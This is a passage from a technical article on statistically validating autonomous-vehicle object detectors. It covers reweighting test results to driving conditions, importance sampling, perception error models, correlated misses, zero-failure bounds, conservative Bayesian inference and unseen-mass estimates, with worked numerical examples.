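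Held-back images lose their value as a test once they influence the repair. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the detector passes, the detector may do well on those images but not on others like them. In the Aquarium result, for example, the small gain on the validation images became a small loss on the test images. Each round of repair therefore needs some new held-back images.

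### What happens to the old evidence

Test images can be reused after the detector's software changes, but the old results apply only to the old version. Running the new version on a million stored images takes only computing time. Road tests are harder to reuse because a recording does not show what the car would have done if the new detector had made it brake earlier.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain why standard statistical methods discard a system's old record after it changes. These methods assume that the probability of failure is the same in testing and in later use, and any change to the system may alter that probability. Building a new record after every update would be extremely expensive.

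Researchers have therefore applied conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the lowest confidence consistent with the test results and a few stated beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a car whose developer is 90% confident, before road testing, that it causes at least 100 times fewer fatalities per mile than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a fatality, the developer can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The developer then updates the software. The number of new fatality-free miles needed to make the same claim depends on how confident the developer is that the new version is no worse:

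| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The initial 90% confidence applied only to the old version. For the remaining doubt, the method assumes the worst case, in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just bad enough to exceed the limit. More fatality-free miles with the old version cannot rule out that case. Beyond a certain point, they make it look more likely and increase the number of miles the new version needs.

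Old evidence is more useful if the developer can argue that the new version is no worse however safe the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini's team give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, which leaves the original system in place and can only prevent some of its failures. If the developer has confidence φ in this argument and the old version has a very long record without failures, the confidence in the new version approaches

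C = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where *n* is the number of failure-free trips with the new version, *p* is the highest acceptable probability of failure per trip and ε is a stricter design goal. With φ = 0.95, p = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the confidence is 95% before any new trips and about 98% after 1,000. Additional trips with the old version cannot raise it further.

This is a reason to prefer a fallback when the old version has a long safe record. A retrained detector may miss people whom the old one found, so the argument does not automatically apply to it. The argument may not apply to a monitor either, if its unnecessary braking causes rear-end collisions. The developer also cannot assume that a monitor will remain as effective after retraining. If Terrosi and colleagues had used the monitor's earlier success rate to predict crashes with the later controller, their estimate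 would have been 39% too low.

The same approach can also apply when only the operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises the confidence from 84% to 90%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. The researchers leave combined changes to software and conditions for future work.

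All these calculations depend on good records. Salako and Muhammad show that failure counts that don't separate missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Developers should therefore record the software version, the sensor data and the type of each failure, so they can later check whether a repair removed it.

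## Estimating how often the failures will occur in use

A retest may show that the detector still misses 30% of objects in fog. Whether the developer can accept that depends partly on how often the vehicle will drive in fog. The developer cannot get this figure from the test, because the tester decided how many foggy images to include.

Suppose fog makes up half of the test but only 1% of driving, and the detector misses 0.1% of objects in clear weather. The test then reports about 15% of objects missed. In use, if objects are equally common in both kinds of weather, the rate is

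0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%.

The failure rate in the test is nearly 40 times the rate in use. A test without any fog would give a rate of 0.1%, only a quarter of the rate in use.

### Reweighting the results

The tester can correct the mix afterwards by working out a miss rate m_c for each condition *c* and weighting it by p_c, the condition's share of the operational profile:

P = Σ_c p_c m_c.

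Weighting each term by harm as well turns the sum into an estimate of risk.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use a similar sum for a lidar detector's false detections, and point out that the mix of conditions in a set of recordings may differ from the mix in use. The sum also shows that a detector that meets a limit in every condition meets it for any mix. A developer who doesn't know the profile can rely on this, but the requirement is strict, because the detector in the example would have to meet the limit even in fog, where it misses 30% of objects.

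Reweighting corrects only how often each condition appears. If the detector misses 30% of objects in generated fog but 20% in real fog, fog adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate in use, not 0.3. The mix within each condition also has to be right. Suppose 80% of the test's foggy images show dense fog, with a miss rate of 37%, and the rest show light fog, with a miss rate of 2%, which gives the 30% average. If only 10% of real fog is dense, the miss rate in real fog is 5.5%, and the overall rate in use is 0.15% instead of 0.4%. For the same reason, testers cannot reweight the results of an adaptive search, which collects the worst foggy scenes. They need new images generated without steering towards failures.

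A single overall rate also hides how much evidence there is for each condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore keep a separate estimate for each situation. After *r* observations, its uncertainty is

u = W / (r + W),

where W is usually 2 for a result with two outcomes. Suppose the detector finds all 18 people in a test of snow at night. The uncertainty is 0.1, and with a starting assumption of 50%, the expected miss rate is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If it also finds all 1,998 people on clear days, the expected rate there is 0.05%. Pooling all 2,016 people would give about 0.05% as well, with no sign that the evidence on snow is thin. CUBICS then combines the situations according to how often each is likely to occur. Herd and colleagues applied it to a YOLOv12 detector and report that it exposed weak situations and gaps in the data that a single rate concealed.

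### Importance sampling

Instead of correcting the mix afterwards, a tester can plan for the correction by drawing hard scenes with known probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of scene *x* in use and q(x) the probability that the tester draws it. Let f(x) be 1 if the detector misses the object and 0 if it finds it. The miss rate in use is

P = Σ_x p(x) f(x) = Σ_x q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The second form only multiplies and divides by q(x), but it turns P into an average over scenes drawn from *q*, in which each miss counts p(x)/q(x) times. With N test scenes, the estimate is

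P̂ = (1/N) Σ_i f(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

This is importance sampling. For 2,000 images with the fog example's miss rates, the calculation looks like this:

| Weather | Share of test (q) | Share of driving (p) | Weight (p/q) | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 300 | 6.00 |
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The weighted misses add up to 7.98, and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.4%.

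To get a standard error of a tenth of the true rate, the tester needs about 25,000 images drawn as they occur in use, or 12,600 from the half-foggy test. The reduction is modest because a quarter of all misses in use happen in clear weather, and these misses remain rare in the test.

Importance sampling saves far more test scenes when the failures are concentrated. Suppose the detector misses people only in one condition, which makes up one in 10,000 encounters, and misses 40% of them there. The miss rate in use is then 4 in 100,000. Measuring it with the same precision would take about 2.5 million ordinary encounters, but only 400 test scenes if half of them come from that condition.

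The ideal *q* would draw only scenes that fail, each in proportion to its probability in use:

q*(x) = f(x) p(x) / P.

Every weight p/q* would then equal P, so a single scene would give the exact answer. Testers would need to know all the failures and P itself to build this distribution, but they can try to approximate it.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimated the failure probability of a neural network that detects runways in simulated images. Each image depended on two numbers, the aircraft's angle of descent and its distance from the runway, and *p* gave the likelihood of each combination during an approach. After each test, a statistical model that needed little computation predicted where the network would fail. The program chose new images where these predictions were uncertain, where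 the model placed the boundary between success and failure, and where it predicted likely failures. Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. With only two inputs, *p* is fairly easy to write down, but the estimate does not cover anything else that varies between approaches, such as the weather.

### How the weights can mislead

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if *q* can produce every kind of scene in which the detector fails. Suppose the detector also misses every object when low sun reflects off a wet road, which happens in 0.5% of driving, and the generator never draws such reflections. The true failure rate is about 0.9%, but the estimate stays at 0.4% however many images the tester adds, while the standard error shrinks and makes the wrong figure look more certain.

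An extreme *q* causes a different problem. Suppose 99.9% of the tester's 10,000 images are foggy. Each miss in fog has a weight of about 0.01, and each miss in clear weather has a weight of 990. The test contains about ten clear images, so the detector will probably miss nothing in them, and the estimate will be 0.3%. In about one in 100 such tests, the detector misses an object in a clear image, and the estimate jumps to 10%.

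The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², helps detect this. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For these 10,000 images, it is about 10.

Drawing part of the test from *p*, for instance from ordinary recordings, guards against both problems. If a tenth of the scenes come from *p*, no weight can exceed 10, and scenes that the generator cannot produce appear in that tenth as often as they do in ordinary driving.

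### Replacing the detector with an error model

A crash usually requires many missed frames, so estimating its probability means simulating whole drives. Generating every camera image would be slow, and the images might still differ from real ones. A perception error model needs no images. It takes the true objects in a simulated scene and returns the detector's probable output. According to *PEM* (2023), such a model should account for the object's position relative to the sensors, properties such as its size and colour, occlusion, and how all of these change over time.

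*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) combines an error model with importance sampling to test an automatic braking system.

1. They ran a YOLOv3 detector on street photographs from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and recorded how well it detected each of 37,498 labelled objects.
2. They trained a small network to predict the probability of detection from 14 numbers that describe the object's type, position, rotation and occlusion.
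3. In the simulator CARLA, a car followed another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the one in front braked suddenly. The simulation had 100 steps, 0.05 seconds apart. At each step, the program drew "detected" or "missed" at random, using the probability from the error model. The car braked if it detected the other car within 10 metres. A gap of less than 2 metres counted as a crash.
4. A second network served as *q* and changed the probability of detection according to the gap between the cars. In ten stages of 100 runs each, the researchers trained it to imitate the most dangerous runs, at most the worst 5%.
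5. They ran the finished *q* 100 more times and weighted each crash by the product of p/q over all its steps.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas this method estimates the overall probability of a crash. The table compares it with plain simulation and with a crude *q* that detected the car ahead half the time, regardless of distance.

| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
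|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection fixed at 50% | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection fixed at 50% | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100, after 1,000 for training *q* | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude method produced the most crashes but the worst estimates. Most of its crashes included misses at distances where they made no difference. These extra misses made the whole sequence extremely improbable, so a few runs with larger weights determined the estimate. With 100 runs, the standard error was only 18% of the estimate, but increasing the number of runs to 1,000 raised the estimate 18,000-fold. A small standard error is little evidence of accuracy when weights vary this much.

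The adaptive method learned to leave detection almost unchanged at safe distances and to lower it only when a miss could cause a crash. The standard error was about three quarters of the estimate, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Nobody can check it directly, because plain simulation would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) also adapts *q* to the state of the simulation, and reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave on four test systems.

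Even a perfect sampler can only give the crash probability according to the error model, and the error model here was fairly weak. Given one object that YOLOv3 detected and one that it missed, the model rated the detected one as easier to detect 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure measures only how well the model ranks objects, but the crash estimate depends on the actual probabilities, because it multiplies them over many frames. If every miss probability is 20% too low, the estimated probability of 20 misses in a row is too low by a factor of nearly 90.

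Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the 14 numbers also leave out the time of day, the weather and reflections from the road. They do not say whether YOLOv3 had already been trained on the photographs used to build the error model. If it had, the miss rates would be too low for new streets.

### Misses in successive frames

Innes and Ramamoorthy also assume that once the model accounts for an object's type, position, rotation and occlusion, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Even a small group of persistent misses would make their estimate far too low. If one car in a million has a shape that the detector never recognises, the crash probability is at least about one in a million, which is 200 million times their estimate.

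Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, instead modelled misses as a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", so the probability of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. In the example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the vehicle hits the stopped car after 14 misses in a row. If another miss follows a miss 90% of the time, and the overall miss rate is still 5%, the probability of such a run is 0.05 × 0.9¹³, or 1.3%, compared with 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for independent misses.

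Piazzoni and colleagues fed such errors to the Apollo driving system while it followed another vehicle to a red light in a simulator. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much greater effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short. Frequent short interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. If the system kept losing track of the pedestrian, it could not estimate their speed and did not brake.

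Testers therefore have to use video to measure how often one miss follows another, separately for each condition. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula for each condition that relates the probability of single-frame errors to the probability of dangerous sequences.

How often a system fails in use depends on whether its errors on successive images are correlated, as well as on its error rate per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs as they taxi. The system examines 12 successive images and has to detect the sign in at least six. The safety target allows it to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. Assuming that misses on different images are independent, Pai derives a limit of 10% on misses per image, at which the system would miss about 5 signs in 100,000. But if the detector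 found each sign in either all 12 images or none, the same 10% would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and uses the independence assumption only to set the limit. To verify that the system meets the target, testers have to count failures over whole sequences.

Correlation also reduces the amount of evidence in a recording. Patel and Jung tested whether a limit on false detections that a lidar detector met in one condition, such as clear weather, also held in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a clear answer. When they counted each recorded sequence as one unit, only 5 did. Their 968 frames of rain came from just 24 scenes. The effective number of frames is roughly

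n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number per scene and ρ the correlation between frames of the same scene. With a correlation of 0.5, the 968 frames would be worth about 47 independent ones.

### Generative models as samplers

Researchers have begun to use generative models to approximate the ideal *q*. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce sensor errors that lead to collisions, and compared over 1,000 of the resulting failures per scenario with failures from plain simulation. The model covered 80% of the range of simulated failures in a scenario with very rare collisions. It missed some failures in which the vehicles moved sideways in unusual ways.

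Such a sampler can also miss a whole type of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), another vehicle could approach a junction from several directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north were far more common and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed collisions from the other directions. The researchers solved this by training a separate model for each scenario, which requires knowing the types of failure in advance.

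A collection of realistic failures isn't enough to estimate their probability. The tester also needs q(x) for each sample, which takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model. A normalizing flow, which turns noise into samples through reversible steps, gives q(x) directly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses a mixture of such flows as *q* for reliability problems in engineering. It also describes an earlier method, NOFIS, that trains a series of flows on nested events, much as Innes and Ramamoorthy approached crashes in stages.

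All these methods still need *p*. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) treats a guided diffusion model as an importance sampler. It notes that classical importance sampling requires a reference distribution or explicit likelihood, which is rarely available in realistic tests of autonomous systems.

The image generator's likelihoods are unreliable estimates of *p* because they reflect the mix of its training data. A generator trained on DOTAv2, an aerial dataset with too many sunny, urban scenes, would assign such scenes too high a likelihood. Text prompts and guidance shift the mix further. A picture's likelihood also depends on its detail. A plain grey street in fog is easier to predict than a row of shop windows, so a generator may give it a higher likelihood even though fog is rare. A generator can at best supply variety within a condition, so the tester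 has to get the condition's share of driving from another source.

### Where the operational profile comes from

The most direct source of data is the vehicles already on the road. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes a Mercedes-Benz project that divides recorded drives into actions, such as following or changing lanes, and fits a short equation to each, so that a car would have to send only a few numbers instead of the full recording. The aim is to learn how often each combination of speeds, distances and manoeuvres occurs.

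Estimating how often conditions occur together is the difficult part. If 1% of driving is in fog and 10% is in the dark, multiplying the two suggests that 0.1% is in both. But fog often forms at night, and if 40% of foggy driving is in the dark, the true share is 0.4%. ISO 21448 requires developers to consider this kind of dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, how best to represent it is an open research question.

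Fleet data can also omit the objects that the detectors miss. Suppose 5% of pedestrians wear dark coats, and the fleet's detectors find 40% of them and 98% of other pedestrians. Only 2.1% of the pedestrians in the data will wear dark coats, and a developer who uses this figure will underestimate the risk to them by more than half. To avoid this, people have to label a sample of the raw recordings.

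Weather records cover many years and don't depend on a detector. But a weather station measures hours of fog at one place, whereas the tester needs the share of the vehicle's encounters with pedestrians that happen in fog. People may drive and walk less in bad weather, so the tester has to combine the records with traffic counts.

Every source has too little data on rare conditions. If a condition appears four times in a year of recordings, the true average could be anywhere from about one to ten times a year. Adding synthetic images improves the estimate of the miss rate in that condition, but not the estimate of how often the condition occurs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no published road test that uses importance sampling to justify less driving. A route has so many relevant properties that their distribution is hard to model, and collecting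 the data to model it would require some of the driving that importance sampling is meant to avoid.

The review also describes a method from ISO 21448 that accounts for the uncertainty about *p*. The developer multiplies an upper limit on the condition's frequency by an upper limit on the failure rate within it. Suppose the developer is 97.5% confident that fog makes up at most 1.5% of driving, and 97.5% confident that the detector misses at most 33% of objects in fog. The developer can then be at least 95% confident that misses in fog affect no more than 0.5% of all objects. For the condition that appeared four times, the upper limit on its frequency is about 2.6 times the estimate, so the limit on its contribution to the miss rate is also about 2.6 times what it would be if the developer used the estimate.

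## What remains unknown when testing stops

A search that finds no failures is some evidence that the detector has few flaws. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the detector has a certain kind of flaw, and let *d* be the search's detection power, the probability that it finds such a flaw if it exists. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the flaw after an empty search is

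π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

The term π(1 − d) is the chance that the flaw exists and the search misses it, and 1 − π is the chance that there is no flaw. If a flaw was 50% likely before the search, and the search finds such flaws 60% of the time, the two terms are 0.20 and 0.50. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability of the flaw from 50% to 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. With a detection power of 95%, the probability would fall to about 5%.

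If the generator cannot produce the inputs that expose a flaw, such as images of low sun reflecting off a wet road, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

Repeating the search may add little. If every run had an independent 60% chance of finding the flaw, a second empty run would lower the probability that the flaw exists from 29% to 14%. But the search may find the same six kinds of flaw out of ten every time and never find the other four, in which case a second empty run would leave the probability at 29%. Software testers call a related problem the pesticide paradox. As Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) explain in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, a system that developers have debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

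### Measuring detection power

A tester can measure detection power by planting flaws, as Sarkar did with simple models. For a detector, the tester might train a copy without any images of wheelchair users and confirm on photographs that the copy misses them. Colleagues who don't know about the flaw then search the copy in the usual way. If they find 12 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated power is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Over that interval, a flaw that was 50% likely before a search would still be 16% to 39% likely after the search found nothing.

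Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, because whoever plants a flaw must be able to describe it and will tend to choose conditions already in the test plan.

Real failures can show whether the search finds flaws that nobody would have thought to plant. The tester collects failures from road recordings, withholds them from the search team, and has the team search the detector version that produced them. But frequent failures come to light first, so the result may overstate how well the search finds rare ones. The test is also unfair if someone used the same failures to choose the factors or tune the generator.

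The tester should also find out why the search missed a flaw. If the generator can produce the scene that exposes the flaw but the search never reached it, a larger search budget may help. If the generator cannot produce that scene, the tester needs another generator or real recordings.

### Estimating the number of unfound flaws

Two searches of the same detector can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch has marks.

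Say one search finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, its 30 flaws imply a total of

N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the true total could plausibly be from about 70 to 140.

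The calculation assumes that a flaw found by one search is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second. In practice, both searches tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose the detector has 500 flaws, 80 of them easy. One search finds 38 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, and the other finds 25 easy flaws and 5 hard ones. By chance, they would share about 12, nearly all of them easy. The tester would see the same counts as before and estimate that 42 flaws remain unfound, when the true number is about 440. Using two different generators reduces this problem, but the estimate still leaves out flaws triggered only by inputs that neither generator can produce.

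The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one search concentrates on night scenes and the other on hidden objects, because they then find few of the same flaws. It also happens if the tester records "dark coats at dusk" and "dark clothes in front of trees" as two flaws when they have one cause.

A count of flaws is also a poor measure of risk, because some flaws almost never cause failures in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such bugs could improve safety less than fixing a few that cause a failure every five years.

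### The zero-failure bound

To limit the failure rate itself, testers can use a sample drawn as events occur in use. If the detector misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, the chance of *n* pedestrians without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

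p ≈ 3/n.

If the detector misses none of 3,000 pedestrians, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most one in 1,000. This limit is 3/n, where n is the number of pedestrians tested, and it rises to about 4.7/n if the detector misses one.

ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning for road tests. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the required distance without hazardous behaviour is −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of such behaviour and α is the accepted probability of passing a system whose true rate is A. If A is one event per 10 million kilometres and α is 5%, the car has to drive about 30 million kilometres without an event. The developer must also argue that the test sufficiently covers the relevant known and unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through the choice of routes.

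The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The sample has the same mix of events as actual use. For generated images, the bound applies to the generator's mix, and to real scenes only as far as the results transfer.
- The trials are independent. If 3,000 frames show only 30 people and the detector either finds or misses each person throughout, there are only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%.
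- The detector does not change during the test.
- Somebody notices every miss, including any that an automatic labeller shares with the detector.

An adaptive search doesn't meet the first two assumptions, so 3,000 images without a failure do not support the 3/n limit.

### Why road testing takes so long

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to fatal crashes. As Zhao and colleagues recount in their 2020 study of road testing, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

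Other safety-critical systems have even stricter targets. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some systems need more reliability than failure-free testing alone could feasibly demonstrate. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software that year. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

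A test record without failures is also weak evidence of how a system will perform over a much longer period than the record covers. If every failure probability was equally plausible at the start, a system that has completed *n* trials without a failure has only about an even chance of completing another *n* without one.

These results concern failures of a whole vehicle or system. Testing a detector for a miss rate of one in 1,000 is quite practical.

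### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n bound ignores everything the developer knew before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that classical confidence, which the bound uses, also differs in meaning from Bayesian confidence. Classical 95% confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test with no failures. Bayesian 95% confidence means that, given the test record and the earlier evidence, there is a 95% probability that the system meets the limit.

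Bayesian calculations normally need a prior, a full description of how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Few assessors can justify one in such detail. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore takes the worst prior that fits the few beliefs they can justify.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate meets a strict goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit *p*. If the test has no failures, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*. A good system then has the highest failure rate the belief allows, and a bad one is as hard as possible to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence is

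C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting C to 95% gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

With the RAND limit, a goal 100 times stricter and θ = 90%, the formula gives the 69 million miles mentioned earlier. With θ = 10%, it gives 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million. The formula also applies to detectors. If the assessor is 90% confident that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, about 830 pedestrians without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below one in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 for the classical bound.

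This saving depends entirely on the evidence for θ. An assessor who takes θ from a synthetic search that found no failures must know how likely the search was to detect them. Otherwise, the calculation only restates an unsupported belief. A failure-free record of any length also cannot support a limit stricter than ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below ε.

The worst-case prior also depends on the measure being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior conservative for one measure, such as the average failure rate, can give overoptimistic results for another, such as confidence in a limit. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the same point about the evidence and the statistical model, so the assessor has to find the worst case again if either changes.

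### When failure records lack detail

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad showed how much this matters when a record lists failures without their type. They considered a safety monitor that can fail by missing a hazard or raising a false alarm. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the total failure rate meets a strict goal. The monitor then makes enough correct decisions to make the assessor 95% confident that the rate is within a looser limit. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the record would have shown their type.

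In one case, the monitor failed after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor knew the type of failure, restoring 95% confidence took about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the type was unknown. That result assumed a small minimum probability for each type of failure. If the assessor could justify only a minimum for the total probability of failure, no number of correct decisions restored the confidence.

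A good monitor might have a very low total failure rate made up almost entirely of false alarms. A missed hazard makes that possibility very implausible and gives the assessor much more reason to think the monitor is bad. If the record shows only "one failure", the assessor can't tell whether it was a missed hazard or a false alarm, which a good monitor could easily have raised. Salako and Muhammad propose doing the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest resulting confidence.

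The analysis also tested the assumption that trials are independent. When it allowed for dependence, more failure-free decisions at first raised the worst-case confidence but eventually lowered it towards zero. A very long record without failures could mean that the monitor had only operated in easy conditions. The same concern applies to a detector test recorded on a few sunny days.

### The probability of something new

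The zero-failure bound covers failures of any kind but does not measure how much of the environment the test has sampled. To measure that, a tester can estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that an event in use will be of a kind that did not appear in the sample. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

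If kind *i* has probability p_i, the chance that it does not appear in *n* independent observations is (1 − p_i)ⁿ. The expected unseen mass is therefore

Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ.

The chance that kind *i* appears exactly once is n p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, its expected value divided by *n* is

Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 observations, which is almost the same as after *n*. The estimate is therefore f₁/n.

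For example, a tester might sort 10,000 encounters from ordinary driving into kinds such as "cyclist, rain, half hidden". If 120 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated unseen mass is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, which means that about one in 83 future encounters would be of a kind not yet seen. If another 45 kinds appear exactly twice, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points.

The estimate does not require a list of the missing kinds, but it also does not show whether the detector would fail on them. If the detector handles nine out of ten of these kinds correctly, and the kinds it fails on are no more common than the rest, those failures add about 0.12 percentage points to the failure rate. As with the zero-failure bound, the encounters must be independent and sampled as they occur in use.

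### Blind-Spot Mass

A kind that has appeared only once or twice may also be a problem, because there is too little data to train or test on. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to every kind with fewer than τ examples:

B(τ) = Σ_x P(x) · [1 if N(x) < τ, otherwise 0],

where P(x) is the probability of state *x* and N(x) is its number of examples. At τ = 1, this is the unseen mass.

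Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass in motion data from wearable sensors and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis. At a threshold of five, both had a blind-spot mass of 0.949, which means about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples. They conclude that poor coverage is a general property of machine-learning systems in use.

The blind-spot mass depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide the states. On a public wearable dataset, they first used 14 activities as the states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. With the same data, the average number of examples per state fell from about 110 to 20. For the 95% result, they divided their own wearable data still more finely. The blind-spot mass is zero with a single state and reaches 100% when the divisions are so fine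 that every example is its own state. The close match between the two datasets is therefore weak evidence of a general law.

The paper also wrongly presents its calculation as a Good–Turing estimate. Pal and colleagues estimate each state's probability by its share of the sample, so a state with no examples gets a probability of zero. At τ = 1, the result would always be zero. At τ = 5, the hospital figure means 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared one to four times in the sample, and it includes nothing for diagnoses that never appeared.

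A model can also do well in states with few examples, because it can learn from examples of similar states. If 95% of the probability is in such states and the model is 90% accurate overall, it must be at least 89% accurate in those states, even if it is perfect everywhere else.

Someone testing a detector must also choose how finely to group the scenes. The test plan with eight factors at four levels has 65,536 combinations, so 10,000 encounters would leave most of them untested. If the tester groups the encounters only by weather, all four kinds will probably appear, but "rain" will include both an adult in full view and a half-hidden child. Useful groups contain scenes that the detector handles similarly, and the tester should choose the groups before counting.

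### Adaptive search and the discovery rate

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and software security testers use Good–Turing to decide when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to surveying species in a rainforest. Each input is an individual, and each behaviour of the program, such as running a certain piece of code, is a species. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new bug, if every bug counts as a new behaviour.

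Many fuzzers are adaptive, or guided. They keep inputs that reach new code and modify them to make more. In Böhme's early experiments, the estimates worked well despite this. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understated the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might stop even though reaching the acceptable risk would take orders of magnitude more testing.

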